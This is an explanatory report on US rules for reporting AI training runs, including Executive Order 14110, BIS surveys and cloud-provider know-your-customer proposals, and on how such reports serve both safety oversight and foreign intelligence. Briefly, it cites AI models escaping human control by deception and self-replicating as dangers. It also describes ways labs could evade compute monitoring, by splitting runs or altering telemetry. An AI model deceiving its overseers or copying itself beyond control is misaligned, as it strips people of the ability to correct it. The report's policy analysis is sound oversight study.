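# Reports on AI training runs as tools of both safety oversight and foreign intelligence

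## What a training-run report says and who can use it

In a training-run report, an AI developer, or the company that rents it computing power, gives a government information about the development of an AI model. The United States began asking for these reports in 2023 so that officials could notice a dangerous model while its developer was still building it. Intelligence agencies can also use this information to learn what a lab can do and what it plans to do next. A foreign lab may not want a rival government to have the information, and a domestic lab may fear that it will leak to competitors.

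An AI model consists largely of numbers called weights. In a training run, thousands of linked chips work through a large body of data, usually for weeks or months, and an algorithm adjusts the weights step by step until the model predicts the data well. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations, mostly multiplications and additions, that the chips perform in a run. The figure 10^26, a one followed by 26 zeros, recurs in American rules. Many developers rent their chips from a cloud provider such as Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure or Google Cloud, so both the developer and the provider may know the size of a run.

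Safety use of a report means using it to find, test or limit models that could cause serious harm. Intelligence use means using it to learn the capabilities, plans or weaknesses of a lab, foreign or domestic, for state security or competition.

### Why governments chose compute as the trigger

A government that wants early notice of powerful models needs something it can measure. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) compares compute with data, algorithms and skilled people, the other things a developer needs. Data and algorithms are easy to copy and hard to trace, and there is no good unit for talent. Chips are physical objects with known speeds, and anyone with access can count them. A cluster large enough for a leading model holds tens of thousands of chips and draws dozens of megawatts. Compute had also tracked models' ability fairly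 well. The compute used to train notable models doubled about every six months between 2010 and early 2023, and developers paid for this growth because larger runs reliably produced better models.

Another reason is that full tests of a model have to wait until the model exists, and by then a thief may have copied the weights, which anyone can run on far fewer chips than the training took. But the developer has to reserve its chips before the run starts. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed that cloud providers check their largest customers much as banks check theirs, and noted that many contracts already specify the total amount of compute. A provider could therefore check a customer before training begins.

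The cloud provider can also see the size of a job without reading the customer's code or data. It bills by the chip-hour, so it knows which chips a customer had and for how long. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) found from interviews with six providers that many also collect figures on power use and on traffic between machines to help keep the service running. Training leaves a recognisable pattern in these figures because many chips work at a steady rate and exchange data with one another, with little traffic to the outside. In one study the paper cites, software trained on such records distinguished between AI workloads of ten designs with 95% accuracy. The paper warned that a 5% error rate might still be too high when a mistake means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator, and that a customer could alter the pattern to avoid detection. *Detecting Hidden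 ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) has since presented a more robust classifier as a minimally invasive tool for regulators.

*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) argues for using compute as a first filter: a large run should lead to a notification and then to tests, and the tests should decide what happens next. Compute does not itself measure danger, and the filter misses small specialised models. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than people can, took fewer than 10^23 operations to train, less than a thousandth of the usual American threshold. The filter also depends on honest reporting. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), no existing regime has an independent technical way to check that a reported total is accurate or that a developer has disclosed all its runs.

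### The fields of a report

Rules and proposals differ in what they ask for. Most of it falls under seven headings, and each has a reader on both sides.

| Field | What a safety official learns | What an intelligence analyst learns |
|---|---|---|
| Identity and owner | Whom to contact, and who is liable, if the model causes harm | Which state, army or company stands behind the lab |
| Training compute | Whether the run is large enough to call for tests | How much the lab can spend, and how close it is to the leaders |
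| Start and end dates | How much time there is to prepare tests | When a competitor's next model is likely to appear |
| Location | Which data centre to inspect, or to shut down in an emergency | Which site to watch, break into or cut off from supplies |
| Security measures | Whether a thief could copy the model | Where the defences are weak |
| Test results | What harm the model could do, and which safeguards fail | What the model could do for an army or a spy agency, and how to defeat it |
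| Control of the weights | Who is able to withdraw or correct the model | Whom to recruit, pressure or hack in order to get a copy |

A cloud provider can supply much of the first four rows from its own records. The last three have to come mainly from the developer, since the provider cannot normally see inside the customer's work. For the identity field, Egan and Heim's list of possible requirements includes the names, dates of birth, nationalities and home addresses of key staff and of beneficial owners (the people who ultimately control a company or hold at least a quarter of it).

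Their scheme was meant for both uses from the start. It would warn officials of sudden advances in AI and close a gap in US export controls, which restricted the sale of advanced chips to China but let Chinese firms rent the same chips through the cloud. One warning sign they suggested was a request for far more compute than current leading models need. Both a safety official and an analyst who follows foreign weapons programmes would want to know about such a customer.

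### What an analyst can calculate

The size of a run depends on three quantities:

training compute = number of chips × useful operations per chip per second × seconds of running time

If 20,000 chips each do 4×10^14 useful operations a second, together they do 8×10^18 a second. At that rate, 10^26 operations take 12.5 million seconds, or about 145 days. Chips average less than their peak speed because they spend part of their time waiting for data or for one another. Engineers call the share of peak speed that a chip achieves its utilisation. If the chips in this example have a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second, their utilisation is 40%.

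Anyone who knows three of the four numbers can derive the fourth. An analyst who has the total, the chip count and the useful speed can work out the duration, so a run that began on 1 January should end around 26 May. The total, the speed and the dates give the number of chips, which a government wants to know about a country whose chip imports it restricts. The chips, the speed and the dates give the total, even if the lab has kept it secret. The chips, the dates and the total give the useful speed, which is perhaps the most commercially damaging number to reveal because it shows how well the lab's engineers run a large cluster. Outsiders rarely have this number. When Epoch AI, a research group, split the growth of training compute into its causes, it had utilisation estimates for only 22 models.

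Some of the inputs can be found without a report. Sastry and colleagues calculated that 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips draw more than 25 megawatts, before networking, storage and cooling. An analyst who can estimate a data centre's power supply from satellite pictures or a building permit can therefore estimate roughly how many chips it holds. Leaving one field out of a report may hide less than it seems to.

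Errors in the inputs carry through to the result. If the analyst knows only that each chip's useful speed is between 3×10^14 and 5×10^14 operations per second, the 145 days become anything from 116 to 193. Heim and colleagues gave an example in which 60,000 H100s reach 10^26 operations in 90 days. That implies about 2.1×10^14 useful operations per chip per second, and 20,000 chips running at that speed would need about 270 days. The formula also assumes that every chip worked on the same run throughout. A customer could instead have trained several smaller models or used part of the cluster to serve its users, so a total based on rental records is an upper limit on the computation used for any one run.

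Even an exact total of training compute is a weak guide to what the finished model can do. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, written with policy staff at Google DeepMind, compares OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-high. o1-high was probably GPT-4o with extra training in step-by-step reasoning. By the article's best guess, this training took less than a tenth of the compute of the original run, yet the score on a hard science test rose from 48% to 77%, partly because o1-high also took longer over each answer. A developer can also train a small model to imitate a large one. The small model gains much of the large one's skill, but the official count often covers only the small model's own run. Tools such as web search add further ability after training. *Beyond Training* (2026) points out that no existing threshold imposes any duty based on the compute a model uses once it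 is in use.

On 4 December 2026, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, said that most of the Claude models it had released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier (IT之家, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026). A rule with its threshold at 10^26 would have missed them. McCandlish said that Anthropic now favours a threshold of 10^25 for large developers. He also acknowledged that publishing the information put Anthropic at a competitive disadvantage, and that labs generally keep their training compute secret for that reason. Total compute alone is therefore still useful to a competitor, though it has become a poorer guide for a safety official.

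One response is to ask for other measurements. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's record of pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Pretraining loss does not reflect the later stages, where models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined many test results to place models on a common scale, without assuming a particular link between compute and ability. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, want each company to log all its computing work, including the type of job, the chip-hours and, in many cases, the user, chip type and model. An auditor could use such a log to check what share of a lab's compute goes to building stronger models, but the log would also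 reveal much of the lab's research programme. As total compute becomes less useful for safety oversight, officials have reason to ask for more detail, which is also what an intelligence service would most like to have.

### Whose run it is

A government can collect reports from labs on its own territory because it has legal authority over them and they cannot easily move their staff and data centres abroad. Labs worry mostly about where the information goes next. Sastry and colleagues, who favour reporting in principle, wrote that a regulator with everyone's reports would have "great insight into the state of frontier capabilities" and into the national-security opportunities that come with them. They expected such a collection to attract both commercial and state spies. Officials could also take secrets to a competing firm simply by changing jobs.

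When a government learns about a foreign lab through its own cloud companies, the cloud provider does the reporting, and the lab has agreed only to a rental contract. Heim and colleagues thought that states would have strong incentives to misuse this kind of access. They pointed to China's National Intelligence Law of 2017, which obliges Chinese citizens and companies to assist intelligence work when told to, and to US orders under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act that in 2022 required Microsoft to give access to at least 42,000 accounts. They also expected that if one country imposed reporting duties alone, some customers and providers would move to places with lighter rules.

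Two rivals may also agree to exchange information, which can benefit both. Sastry and colleagues recall the "missile gap" of the Cold War, when mistaken estimates of Soviet missile strength created dangerous political pressure in the United States to build more missiles. They add, however, that openness could speed up a race in some cases. The difficulty is how much each side must reveal to prove that it is keeping the agreement. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements, four of which set compute limits. Their outright bans start at totals between 10^24 and 10^27 operations. A lab can show that a run stayed below such a limit without disclosing how it trained the model or what the model can do, but an inspector who checks the claim may see a good deal of both.

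These arrangements raise two questions. The first, about deterrence, is whether labs, customers or foreign governments will report less, take their business elsewhere or refuse to take part if they expect an intelligence agency to read what they report. The second is about firewalls, the legal, organisational or technical barriers that keep information given for one purpose from being used for another. For example, a law might forbid the custodian, the body that receives and holds the reports, to pass them to an intelligence agency. Can such a barrier hold when the same government runs both bodies, and can the people who file the reports tell whether it does?

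## The 2023 US order that made developers report training runs

On 30 October 2023 President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Section 4.2 required AI developers to tell the government about their largest training runs, a duty that lasted less than fifteen months. An executive order instructs federal agencies, and it can bind private companies only where an existing law gives the president power over them. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, which Congress had passed in 1950, early in the Korean War, to keep the armed forces supplied. The government therefore had to justify the reports as a defence measure even where their purpose was safety.

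### Who had to report, and what

Section 4.2(a) applied to companies developing, or "demonstrating an intent to develop", potential dual-use foundation models. The order defined these as models that are trained on broad data, have at least tens of billions of weights and work across many kinds of task. They also had to perform well, or be easy to modify to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order's three examples were helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, and escaping human control by deception. A model still met the definition if its developer added safeguards against such uses.

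Section 4.2(b) used compute as a stand-in for these abilities. It required the Secretary of Commerce to set technical conditions for reporting and update them regularly, after consulting the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy and the Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the US intelligence agencies. Until the Secretary set them, the duty covered any model whose training took more than 10^26 operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower. The protein model AlphaFold 2 would have fallen below both thresholds.

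Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster also had to report its existence, location and total computing power. The rule covered clusters with a theoretical maximum of at least 10^20 operations per second, on machines in a single data centre with links faster than 100 gigabits per second. Reaching that threshold takes 100,000 chips that each peak at 10^15 operations per second. At 40% utilisation, such a cluster could finish a training run of 10^26 operations in about 29 days. A cluster of 20,000 such chips would fall below the threshold but could complete the same run in 145 days. Officials would therefore have learned about the largest sites from the cluster reports, but not about every site able to host a reportable run.

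Developers owed the government three kinds of information:

- their current and planned work on training dual-use models, including how they protected the training process against sophisticated attackers;
- who owned and who possessed the weights, and the physical and digital measures that guarded them;
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for harmful behaviour, and what the company had done in response.

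The National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US standards agency, was to write guidance on red-team testing. Until then, companies had to report the results of any tests they had run on four dangers: easier access to biological weapons, the discovery and exploitation of software flaws, the use of software to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication. They did not have to run these tests, so a company that tested less had less to disclose. The results on software flaws would also have interested an agency that breaks into foreign networks, since they could show which model might help it do so.

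### Why a production law supplied the authority

Congress had not passed a law requiring AI developers to report training runs. Section 705 of the Defense Production Act allows the president to demand information from "any person" when he considers it necessary or appropriate for carrying out the Act. In 2003 Congress added that this power covers studies of how well American industry can support the national defence. An earlier executive order had delegated the power to the Commerce Department, which passed it to its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which also runs export controls. BIS already used the power to survey other industries.

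BIS set out its legal reasoning in *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models*, published in the Federal Register in September 2024. BIS argued that makers of military equipment, signals intelligence devices and security software were already using AI, and that stronger models would improve their products. The government therefore had to be ready to ensure that defence firms could get such models, so it needed to know how many companies were building them, whether the models were reliable enough for military use and whether an enemy could disable or manipulate them. It also needed to know what foreign adversaries or terrorists might do with them.

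Critics objected that the Act exists to get goods produced for national defence and gives no general power to supervise a civilian technology. The Act does define national defence broadly, including homeland security and "any directly related activity", and section 705 leaves much to the president's discretion. But the information collected has to serve the administration of the Act itself. Counting the companies able to supply advanced models easily fits that purpose, while testing whether a model can copy itself to other computers fits it much less well. BIS linked safety tests to the Act indirectly, by arguing that the results would help the government decide whether the defence industry needed more investment.

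The argument also affected the purpose of the reports, because promising to use them only for safety would have weakened BIS's claim to be allowed to collect them. BIS wrote that the information would help the government decide whether to "stimulate development" of dual-use models or to support particular types. It added that policymakers needed an up-to-date picture of the industry's international competitiveness. These are already intelligence uses, directed at domestic labs. The trade press report *Commerce proposes new rules to monitor advanced AI capabilities* (WorldECR, 2024) likewise described the proposal's aim as "assessing defence-relevant AI capabilities".

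### The first survey and the plan for quarterly reports

The order gave the Commerce Department 90 days to begin requiring reports. On 26 January 2024, two days before the deadline, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning to develop dual-use models. In September the bureau proposed replacing the one-time survey with a permanent reporting system. *Commerce proposes rule to collect frontier AI and computing cluster data*, by the law firm Paul, Weiss, quotes an official statement that the rule would "bolster our national defense".

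Under the proposal (Federal Register, 2024), a company that had a training run or cluster above the thresholds, or planned one within six months, would email BIS by 15 January, 15 April, 15 July and 15 October each year. BIS would reply with detailed questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer. It would then have 14 days to fill any gaps in its answer, or seven days if the answer was complete but needed clarifying. After any notification, the company would have to write again in each of the next seven quarters, even if it had nothing to report.

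These dates would often have given officials a long warning. A lab that was planning in April to start a run on 1 October would have had to notify BIS by 15 April and would probably have answered the bureau's questions by June. But the warning depended on the lab planning early. If it decided on 20 July to start a run on 1 August, its first notification would have been due on 15 October, after eleven weeks of training, when a 145-day run would have been half finished.

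BIS kept the 10^26 threshold but left biological models to a separate survey. It raised the minimum link speed for clusters from 100 to 300 gigabits per second and dropped the condition that all the machines be in one data centre. It also specified that a multiplication followed by an addition, the basic step of AI training, would count as two operations. A lab that counted the pair as one would have reported a run of 1.6×10^26 operations as 0.8×10^26, below the threshold.

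Another change might have let labs leave some models unreported. The order had counted all the compute used to train a model, while the proposal applied to any "training run" above 10^26 operations. Suppose a lab used 8×10^25 operations for a model's first stage of training and 4×10^25 for a later stage of reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and learns from its scores. The order covered such a model because the total is 1.2×10^26. Under the proposal, the lab could have argued that it had carried out two runs, each too small to report. BIS could have answered that its definition of training included both stages, but the text did not plainly require companies to add them together.

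BIS also expanded the list of questions. It stated that the order required four categories of information, but the order contains only three. The fourth in BIS's list was other information about a model's safety and reliability, "or activities or risks that present concerns to U.S. national security". Under the proposal, the questions also "may not be limited to" the listed topics, so a developer that knew when it would have to report could not know how much it would have to reveal.

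The rule would have applied to US citizens and permanent residents, to organisations formed under US law, including their foreign branches, and to anyone in the United States. A Chinese lab training a model in China would not have had to report to BIS. To learn about foreign labs that rented American chips, the government used a different part of the order, which called for reports from cloud providers.

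### What the confidentiality clause forbids

BIS called the information "extremely sensitive" and asked the public how to collect and store it. It promised to treat everything it received as confidential under section 705(d) of the Act, which protects information that the president considers confidential or that the supplier has asked to keep confidential. Nobody may publish or disclose such information unless the president determines that withholding it would harm the national defence. Anyone who wilfully breaks the rule faces a fine of up to $10,000, a year in prison, or both.

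The clause clearly prevents an official from giving a lab's report to a newspaper or a competitor. It is much less clear whether it stops BIS from giving the report to another agency, because the clause neither defines "disclosed" nor mentions agencies. Section 705 once explicitly restricted the sharing of some data between agencies. In 1953 Congress added a paragraph about data from the Office of Price Stabilization, which had controlled prices during the Korean War. The paragraph prohibited disclosing those data "either to the public or to another Federal agency", with exceptions for Congress and the Justice Department. Congress removed the paragraph in 1992.

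A government lawyer could infer from this that the general clause allows sharing between agencies, since Congress added words when it wanted to prevent such sharing. The lawyer could add that the Act gives the information to the president, and that BIS and the intelligence agencies all work for him. A company's lawyer could reply that the 1953 paragraph shows that "disclosed" can mean disclosure to an agency, and that Congress was only tidying the statute in 1992, decades after the price office closed, and left the general rule unchanged. The government's reading seems stronger. If the general clause banned sharing between agencies, it would need a list of permitted recipients like the old paragraph's for the government to work normally, and it has none.

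Even if the company's lawyer is right, the protection is weak. The president can lift it by finding that secrecy would harm the national defence, and an intelligence agency would cite national defence when asking for the reports. The clause does not require him to consult a court, publish the finding or tell the company. It also restricts only who may receive the information, not what an authorised reader may do with it. Section 705(a) does require officials to define the scope and purpose of an inquiry before they begin, which limits what they may collect but does not bind them to that purpose afterwards. The clause therefore protects trade secrets from the public but does almost nothing to stop reports collected for safety from being used for intelligence.

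### Which agencies could see the reports

The order required companies to provide their information to "the Federal Government" without naming a department. BIS became the custodian, and notifications were to go to a BIS email address. The bureau had its own reasons to study which labs were ahead and what they needed, because its export controls aim to keep advanced chips and other technology from foreign rivals.

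BIS also planned to collect the quarterly reports under an existing approval for industry surveys. It carries out those surveys at the request of the Department of Defense (which includes the NSA), the armed services, the Department of Homeland Security, NASA and others, and adapts some questions to "the needs of the partner agency". BIS therefore chose a system it already ran for military customers. However, an agency that asks for a survey might receive only a summary, so this arrangement does not prove that any official outside BIS read a lab's answers.

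The Director of National Intelligence had a formal role in setting the thresholds that determined which labs would have to report, but being consulted on the thresholds did not carry a right to read the reports. Section 4.2 and the BIS proposal neither named an intelligence agency as a recipient nor excluded one. It is therefore unclear from the published rules whether analysts at the NSA or the CIA ever used the survey answers.

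### Compliance and revocation

Some companies evidently answered the first survey, since the proposal set out next steps for those that had already submitted complete information. BIS did not name them and mentioned no refusals. It estimated that between zero and 15 companies, all well-resourced technology firms, exceeded the thresholds in September 2024, and that the 10^26 threshold was above "all or virtually all models in use". The survey had therefore asked mainly about plans. BIS estimated that the paperwork would take all new respondents a combined 5,000 hours a year. Split among 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or two months' work for one person, so the paperwork was a smaller burden for firms of that size than the information they would have to reveal.

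This is weak evidence on whether intelligence use deters cooperation, because answering was compulsory. A person who wilfully failed to comply risked prison, and a court could enforce a subpoena by punishing refusal as contempt. The companies also could not easily leave American jurisdiction. A lab worried about its secrets was more likely to give vague answers or plan runs just under the threshold than to refuse openly, and neither tactic would show up in a count of replies. The published complaint about the Defense Production Act concerned the reach of presidential power, not spying. BIS did not hide the defence purpose, so companies could expect security officials to take an interest in their reports.

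Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office. He did so through Executive Order 14148, "Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions", according to the Congressional Research Service's briefing for members of Congress, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence". A later order, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), refers back to it. Judging by these titles, the new administration thought the old policy held the industry back. AGORA, an online tracker of AI rules, lists the BIS proposal as not finalised in its entry *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). In 2026 Executive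 Order 14409 took up some of the old order's tasks, this time through voluntary oversight of advanced models.

The revocation removed the instruction to collect reports but left the Defense Production Act in place. The power to demand information lasts until two years after the Act expires, so another president could order a similar survey without going to Congress. Section 705 also does not require the government to destroy information once the purpose of collecting it has gone, so the answers from early 2024 could remain in government files after the safety programme ended.

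### The threshold against the models of 2026

When BIS wrote its proposal, almost every model was too small to report. BIS set the threshold with larger future runs in mind, and Epoch AI expected that it would eventually cover a great many models unless it was raised. At Anthropic, however, most of the Claude models released in 2026 fell below the threshold. Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, gave the same account as McCandlish in December 2026 and wrote that public estimates of the models' compute were usually too high.

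The 2023 order might still have applied to Anthropic, since "most" leaves room for larger models. A single training run above the threshold, or a large enough cluster, would have required the company to report to BIS. BIS could then have asked about all its work on dual-use models, because the definition of such a model sets no minimum amount of compute. The order also told the Commerce Department to keep its thresholds up to date, as *Training Compute Thresholds* recommended for any rule of this kind. The order was most likely to miss an efficient lab with only modest clusters, which might have built a leading model without having to file.

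Anthropic has preferred a threshold of 10^25 operations since June 2026. According to IT之家, it had earlier called 10^26 a starting point when it supported SB 53, California's law on frontier AI. McCandlish expected the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most developers, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than they do, though it hasn't seen their figures. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, opposed the lower threshold because of its cost to smaller developers. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reported him as saying that leading models use roughly 10^27 operations, about a hundred times the cutoff. He spoke on 30 November, four days before Anthropic's disclosure. Both figures can be right if the largest models need ten times as much compute as most of Anthropic's, but policymakers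 could not tell from public information how many models a given threshold would cover.

The gap between public estimates and the truth also shows how useful a report would be to an analyst. In the comments on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong, Vladimir Nesov revised his estimates after the disclosure. He had guessed that Anthropic's Opus 4 models took about 3×10^26 operations in their first stage of training, the work of some 50,000 H100 chips. Anthropic had given only an upper limit, and only for "most" models, yet Nesov used it to halve his estimate of the number of chips to 25,000 and to cut his estimate of the weights that the model uses at each step from 650 billion to 450 billion. He also lowered his figure for how efficiently the chips run and his forecast for the company's next large model. These are still guesses, and an exact total from a mandatory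 report would have narrowed them much further.

An error of this size can mislead a government about which labs to watch. The cluster of 20,000 chips described earlier needs 145 days for a run of 10^26 operations. If analysts believe that a leading model needs 3×10^26 operations, they will calculate that the cluster would take 434 days to train one, and they may dismiss its owner as a competitor. If 10^26 is enough, the owner could have such a model in 145 days. The corrected figure would also help a foreign lab with few chips by showing that it could train a leading model. Other commenters in the LessWrong thread concluded that secret projects would be harder to catch than designers of international compute limits had assumed. Nesov thought this depended on how much compute the most dangerous abilities require.

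Anthropic published this information voluntarily, along with its record of pretraining loss. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) described that record as among the most sensitive secrets of a leading lab. Kaplan's chart of the losses ended with three unreleased models, from August, September and November 2026. BIS would have wanted to know about such models, and foreign intelligence services could read about them at the same time as everyone else. Kaplan wrote that he was "responding in kind" to OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who had published OpenAI's record two weeks earlier and proposed that labs use such measurements to set common limits. Each company chose what to publish and received comparable information from a rival, whereas the 2023 order would have required a company to answer whatever BIS asked without learning anything about its competitors.

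## Cloud providers' reports on foreign customers

The developers' duty to report did not apply to labs abroad, so in January 2024 BIS proposed that American cloud providers report on the foreign labs that rented their chips. The labs' own governments would have had no part in the reporting. This proposal is the clearest case, among the AI rules of the period, of a safety report that is also foreign intelligence.

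### An order against hackers

*Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (Trump, 2021) directed the Commerce Department to make cloud providers verify the identity of their foreign customers. Trump signed it as Executive Order 13984 on 19 January, the last full day of his first term. The order does not mention AI. It was aimed at foreign hackers who rented American servers, launched attacks from them and moved on before investigators could obtain the records through legal process. Resellers, which buy computing power from a provider and rent it out again, made the hackers even harder to trace.

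The order rests on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets a president regulate dealings with foreigners after declaring a national emergency. Barack Obama had declared one in 2015 over cyber attacks. The act was an easier legal basis for the order than the Defense Production Act, because the Commerce Department did not have to connect a customer check to the supply of military goods.

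Trump's order listed the records that providers should keep, including names, payment details and internet addresses, and told the department to limit third parties' access to them. Under section 7(d), however, nothing in the order "prohibits or otherwise restricts authorized intelligence" work. The clause gave no agency a new right to read the records, but it ruled out the argument that the order barred their use for intelligence. The department also had to consult the Director of National Intelligence, among other officials, before it exempted a provider or cut off a foreign customer.

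The order allowed 180 days for a proposal. The department instead asked the public for ideas in September 2021, two months after that deadline, and received 21 comments. It had still not proposed any rules when Biden signed Executive Order 14110 in October 2023. Section 4.2(c) of that order required the rules to cover training runs as well. A provider would have to report whenever a foreign person did business with it to train a large AI model that could help with cyber attacks, giving at least the customer's identity and the existence of the run.

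### What BIS proposed

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), published on 29 January, combined the two orders in one set of rules. Before opening an account, a provider would have had to collect a foreign customer's name, address, email, telephone number and means of payment, including any credit card or cryptocurrency wallet number. It would also have had to record the IP address, date and time of each visit to the account. The same checks would have applied to beneficial owners. BIS dropped the national identity number from Trump's list because comments persuaded it that checking these numbers would be too burdensome.

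"Foreign" meant anyone who was not a US person, so the proposal treated a Canadian university and a Chinese army contractor alike. Providers could design their own checks as long as the checks gave them a reasonable belief that they knew who the customer was.

The provider would have kept these records itself for two years after the account closed or was last used. BIS chose that period so that law enforcement could ask for the records if an account came under suspicion. Training reports, however, would have gone to BIS even if no one suspected the customer or asked for the information. A provider exempted from the customer checks because of its good security practices would still have had to file these reports.

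A provider had to report when it had "knowledge" of a deal that resulted, or could result, in a foreign person training a covered model. Knowledge included awareness of a high probability of such a deal, which BIS could infer if a company had deliberately avoided the facts. One of BIS's examples was an American company that invests in a foreign lab partly by giving it cloud credits and has reason to believe the lab will use them to train such a model. BIS defined covered models by what they could do for an attacker, such as finding software flaws, choosing targets or spreading disinformation, and left the size threshold to later notices.

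The provider had 15 calendar days to file. The Bureau of Industry and Security wanted the report to contain:

- the identity details from the customer check, including the ultimate owner and the log of visits to the account;
- the estimated number of operations in the training run;
- the expected start and completion dates;
- information on training practices, including the model of the main AI chips;
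- the lab's rules for protecting the weights, and any breach in the past four years that had given someone unauthorised access to its weights or source code.

BIS mentioned only the identity details and the existence of the run in its introduction to the proposal. The other reporting requirements appeared some thirty pages later, in the draft rules. After receiving a report, BIS could have asked for anything else that concerned national security, and the provider would again have had 15 days to answer.

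The list did not include test results, and the draft gave BIS no power to order tests. BIS would have learned how large a foreign model was and how well the lab guarded it, but not whether the model could help someone break into a bank. A report on a foreign lab would therefore have been useful to an intelligence analyst but would have given a safety official little to act on.

Resellers abroad would have had to follow the same procedures. A reseller would have reported a training run to its American supplier within 15 days, and the supplier would have passed the report to BIS within 30 days of the deal. If a reseller kept failing to comply, the supplier would have had to suspend its service. BIS expected resellers to cooperate and counted no cost to them beyond the paperwork. But a reseller in Germany, for example, would have given the names of its largest customers to a company that might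 prefer to sell to them directly. BIS could not estimate the number of foreign resellers because providers treat that information as a trade secret. The new rules would have given BIS this information by requiring each provider to submit a list of its foreign resellers with its yearly certificate, along with a description of its customer base abroad.

The Secretary of Commerce could also have told providers to refuse a particular foreign customer, or customers in a whole country, or to serve them only on certain conditions. The Secretary would first have needed reasonable grounds to believe that the customer, or a significant number of people in that country, used American cloud services for cyber attacks. A ban would have lasted up to a year, with extensions. Training a large model would not by itself have justified a ban. In its separate reviews of providers, however, BIS could have recommended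 measures against the risk that their services might help "to train a foreign-owned large AI model" with cyber capabilities, whoever the foreign owner was.

### One report from contract to reader

Suppose the rules are in force and BIS has set the threshold at 10^26 operations. A lab in Lyon wants to train a model with 1.2×10^26 operations on 20,000 chips, each doing 4×10^14 useful operations a second. The run will take about 174 days.

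In February the lab opens an account with an American provider. One founder owns 30% of the lab, so the provider records her name and address and checks her passport. It does not record an investor with 15% unless he exercises substantial control. On 1 March the lab signs a contract for the chips, with training to begin on 1 April. The provider has 15 days from the signing to report, so its report is due by 16 March, about two weeks before training begins.

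The provider can fill in most of the form from its own files, but it has to ask the lab about the lab's security rules and history of breaches. The lab may first learn of the report from this request, and the draft gives the lab no right to see what the provider files or to correct mistakes. If the lab refuses to discuss its breaches, the provider has to choose between filing an incomplete report and losing the sale. The Bureau of Industry and Security expected a report to take 20 minutes on average, which seems too short because the report has to cover four years of another company's security failures.

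BIS based its cost estimate on two employees at grade GS-12, a middle rank of the civil service, each spending ten hours on every notification. It assumed 500 notifications and a rate of $102.30 an hour. BIS put the total at $409,200, but those figures give $1,023,000. The lower total would cover four hours per employee on each notification. Either way, BIS planned for a small office, and it did not separate training reports from the other filings that the office would read.

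Those two readers can work out more than the form asks for. They can estimate the number of chips from the total number of operations, the dates and the type of chip. If they know that the chip peaks at 10^15 operations a second and guess that the lab achieves between 30% and 50% of this, they get between 16,000 and 26,700 chips. They also know that the model should finish training around 21 September. The log of visits shows where the lab's engineers work and at what hours. American agencies use identifiers like their email addresses and telephone numbers to select foreigners' communications under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act.

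A safety official could use the report to ask the provider more questions or raise the matter with the French government, but BIS has no authority over the lab itself. An intelligence analyst could use the report at once. The draft does not require BIS to send reports to an intelligence agency, but it does not forbid BIS to share them, and its limits on access bind only the provider and its resellers. If the Secretary considered a ban on French customers, the Director of National Intelligence would take part in a consultation that includes a review of the evidence. The lab would have no way to find out whether the report about it had reached that consultation.

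### Which comments were about spying

The public had until 29 April 2024 to respond. BIS received nearly 500 comments, according to *Microsoft argues for targeted know your customer requirements for cloud service providers* (Friedman, 2024). Microsoft, which would have had to comply, accepted customer checks in a narrower form. Friedman quotes its request to remove "burdensome and ineffective data collection requirements".

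Many objections were about cost. NetChoice (2024), a trade association of internet companies, called the identity checks hugely burdensome. BSA, which represents software makers, wanted training reports only for very large runs and suggested the threshold in Biden's order, 10^26 operations. ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), from an innovation policy think tank, agreed with the goal but predicted that the rules would not achieve it. BIS's own estimates varied widely, from 25 to 1,837 affected companies and from $270,672 to $171.7 million in costs to them.

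A firewall would not address these complaints. Providers have to pay for identity checks, and hackers can defeat them with forged passports, regardless of who reads the results.

Other comments concerned what the government would learn. In CDT (2024), the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, supported the aim of keeping hackers off American servers but objected to the duty to report subscribers' information. The group said it had worked for over 25 years to protect such data from "unwarranted government access". i2Coalition (2024), which represents companies that run the internet's infrastructure, had "grave concerns" on behalf of users around the world who value the privacy of their personal and commercial information, and expected the rules to ultimately harm American national security.

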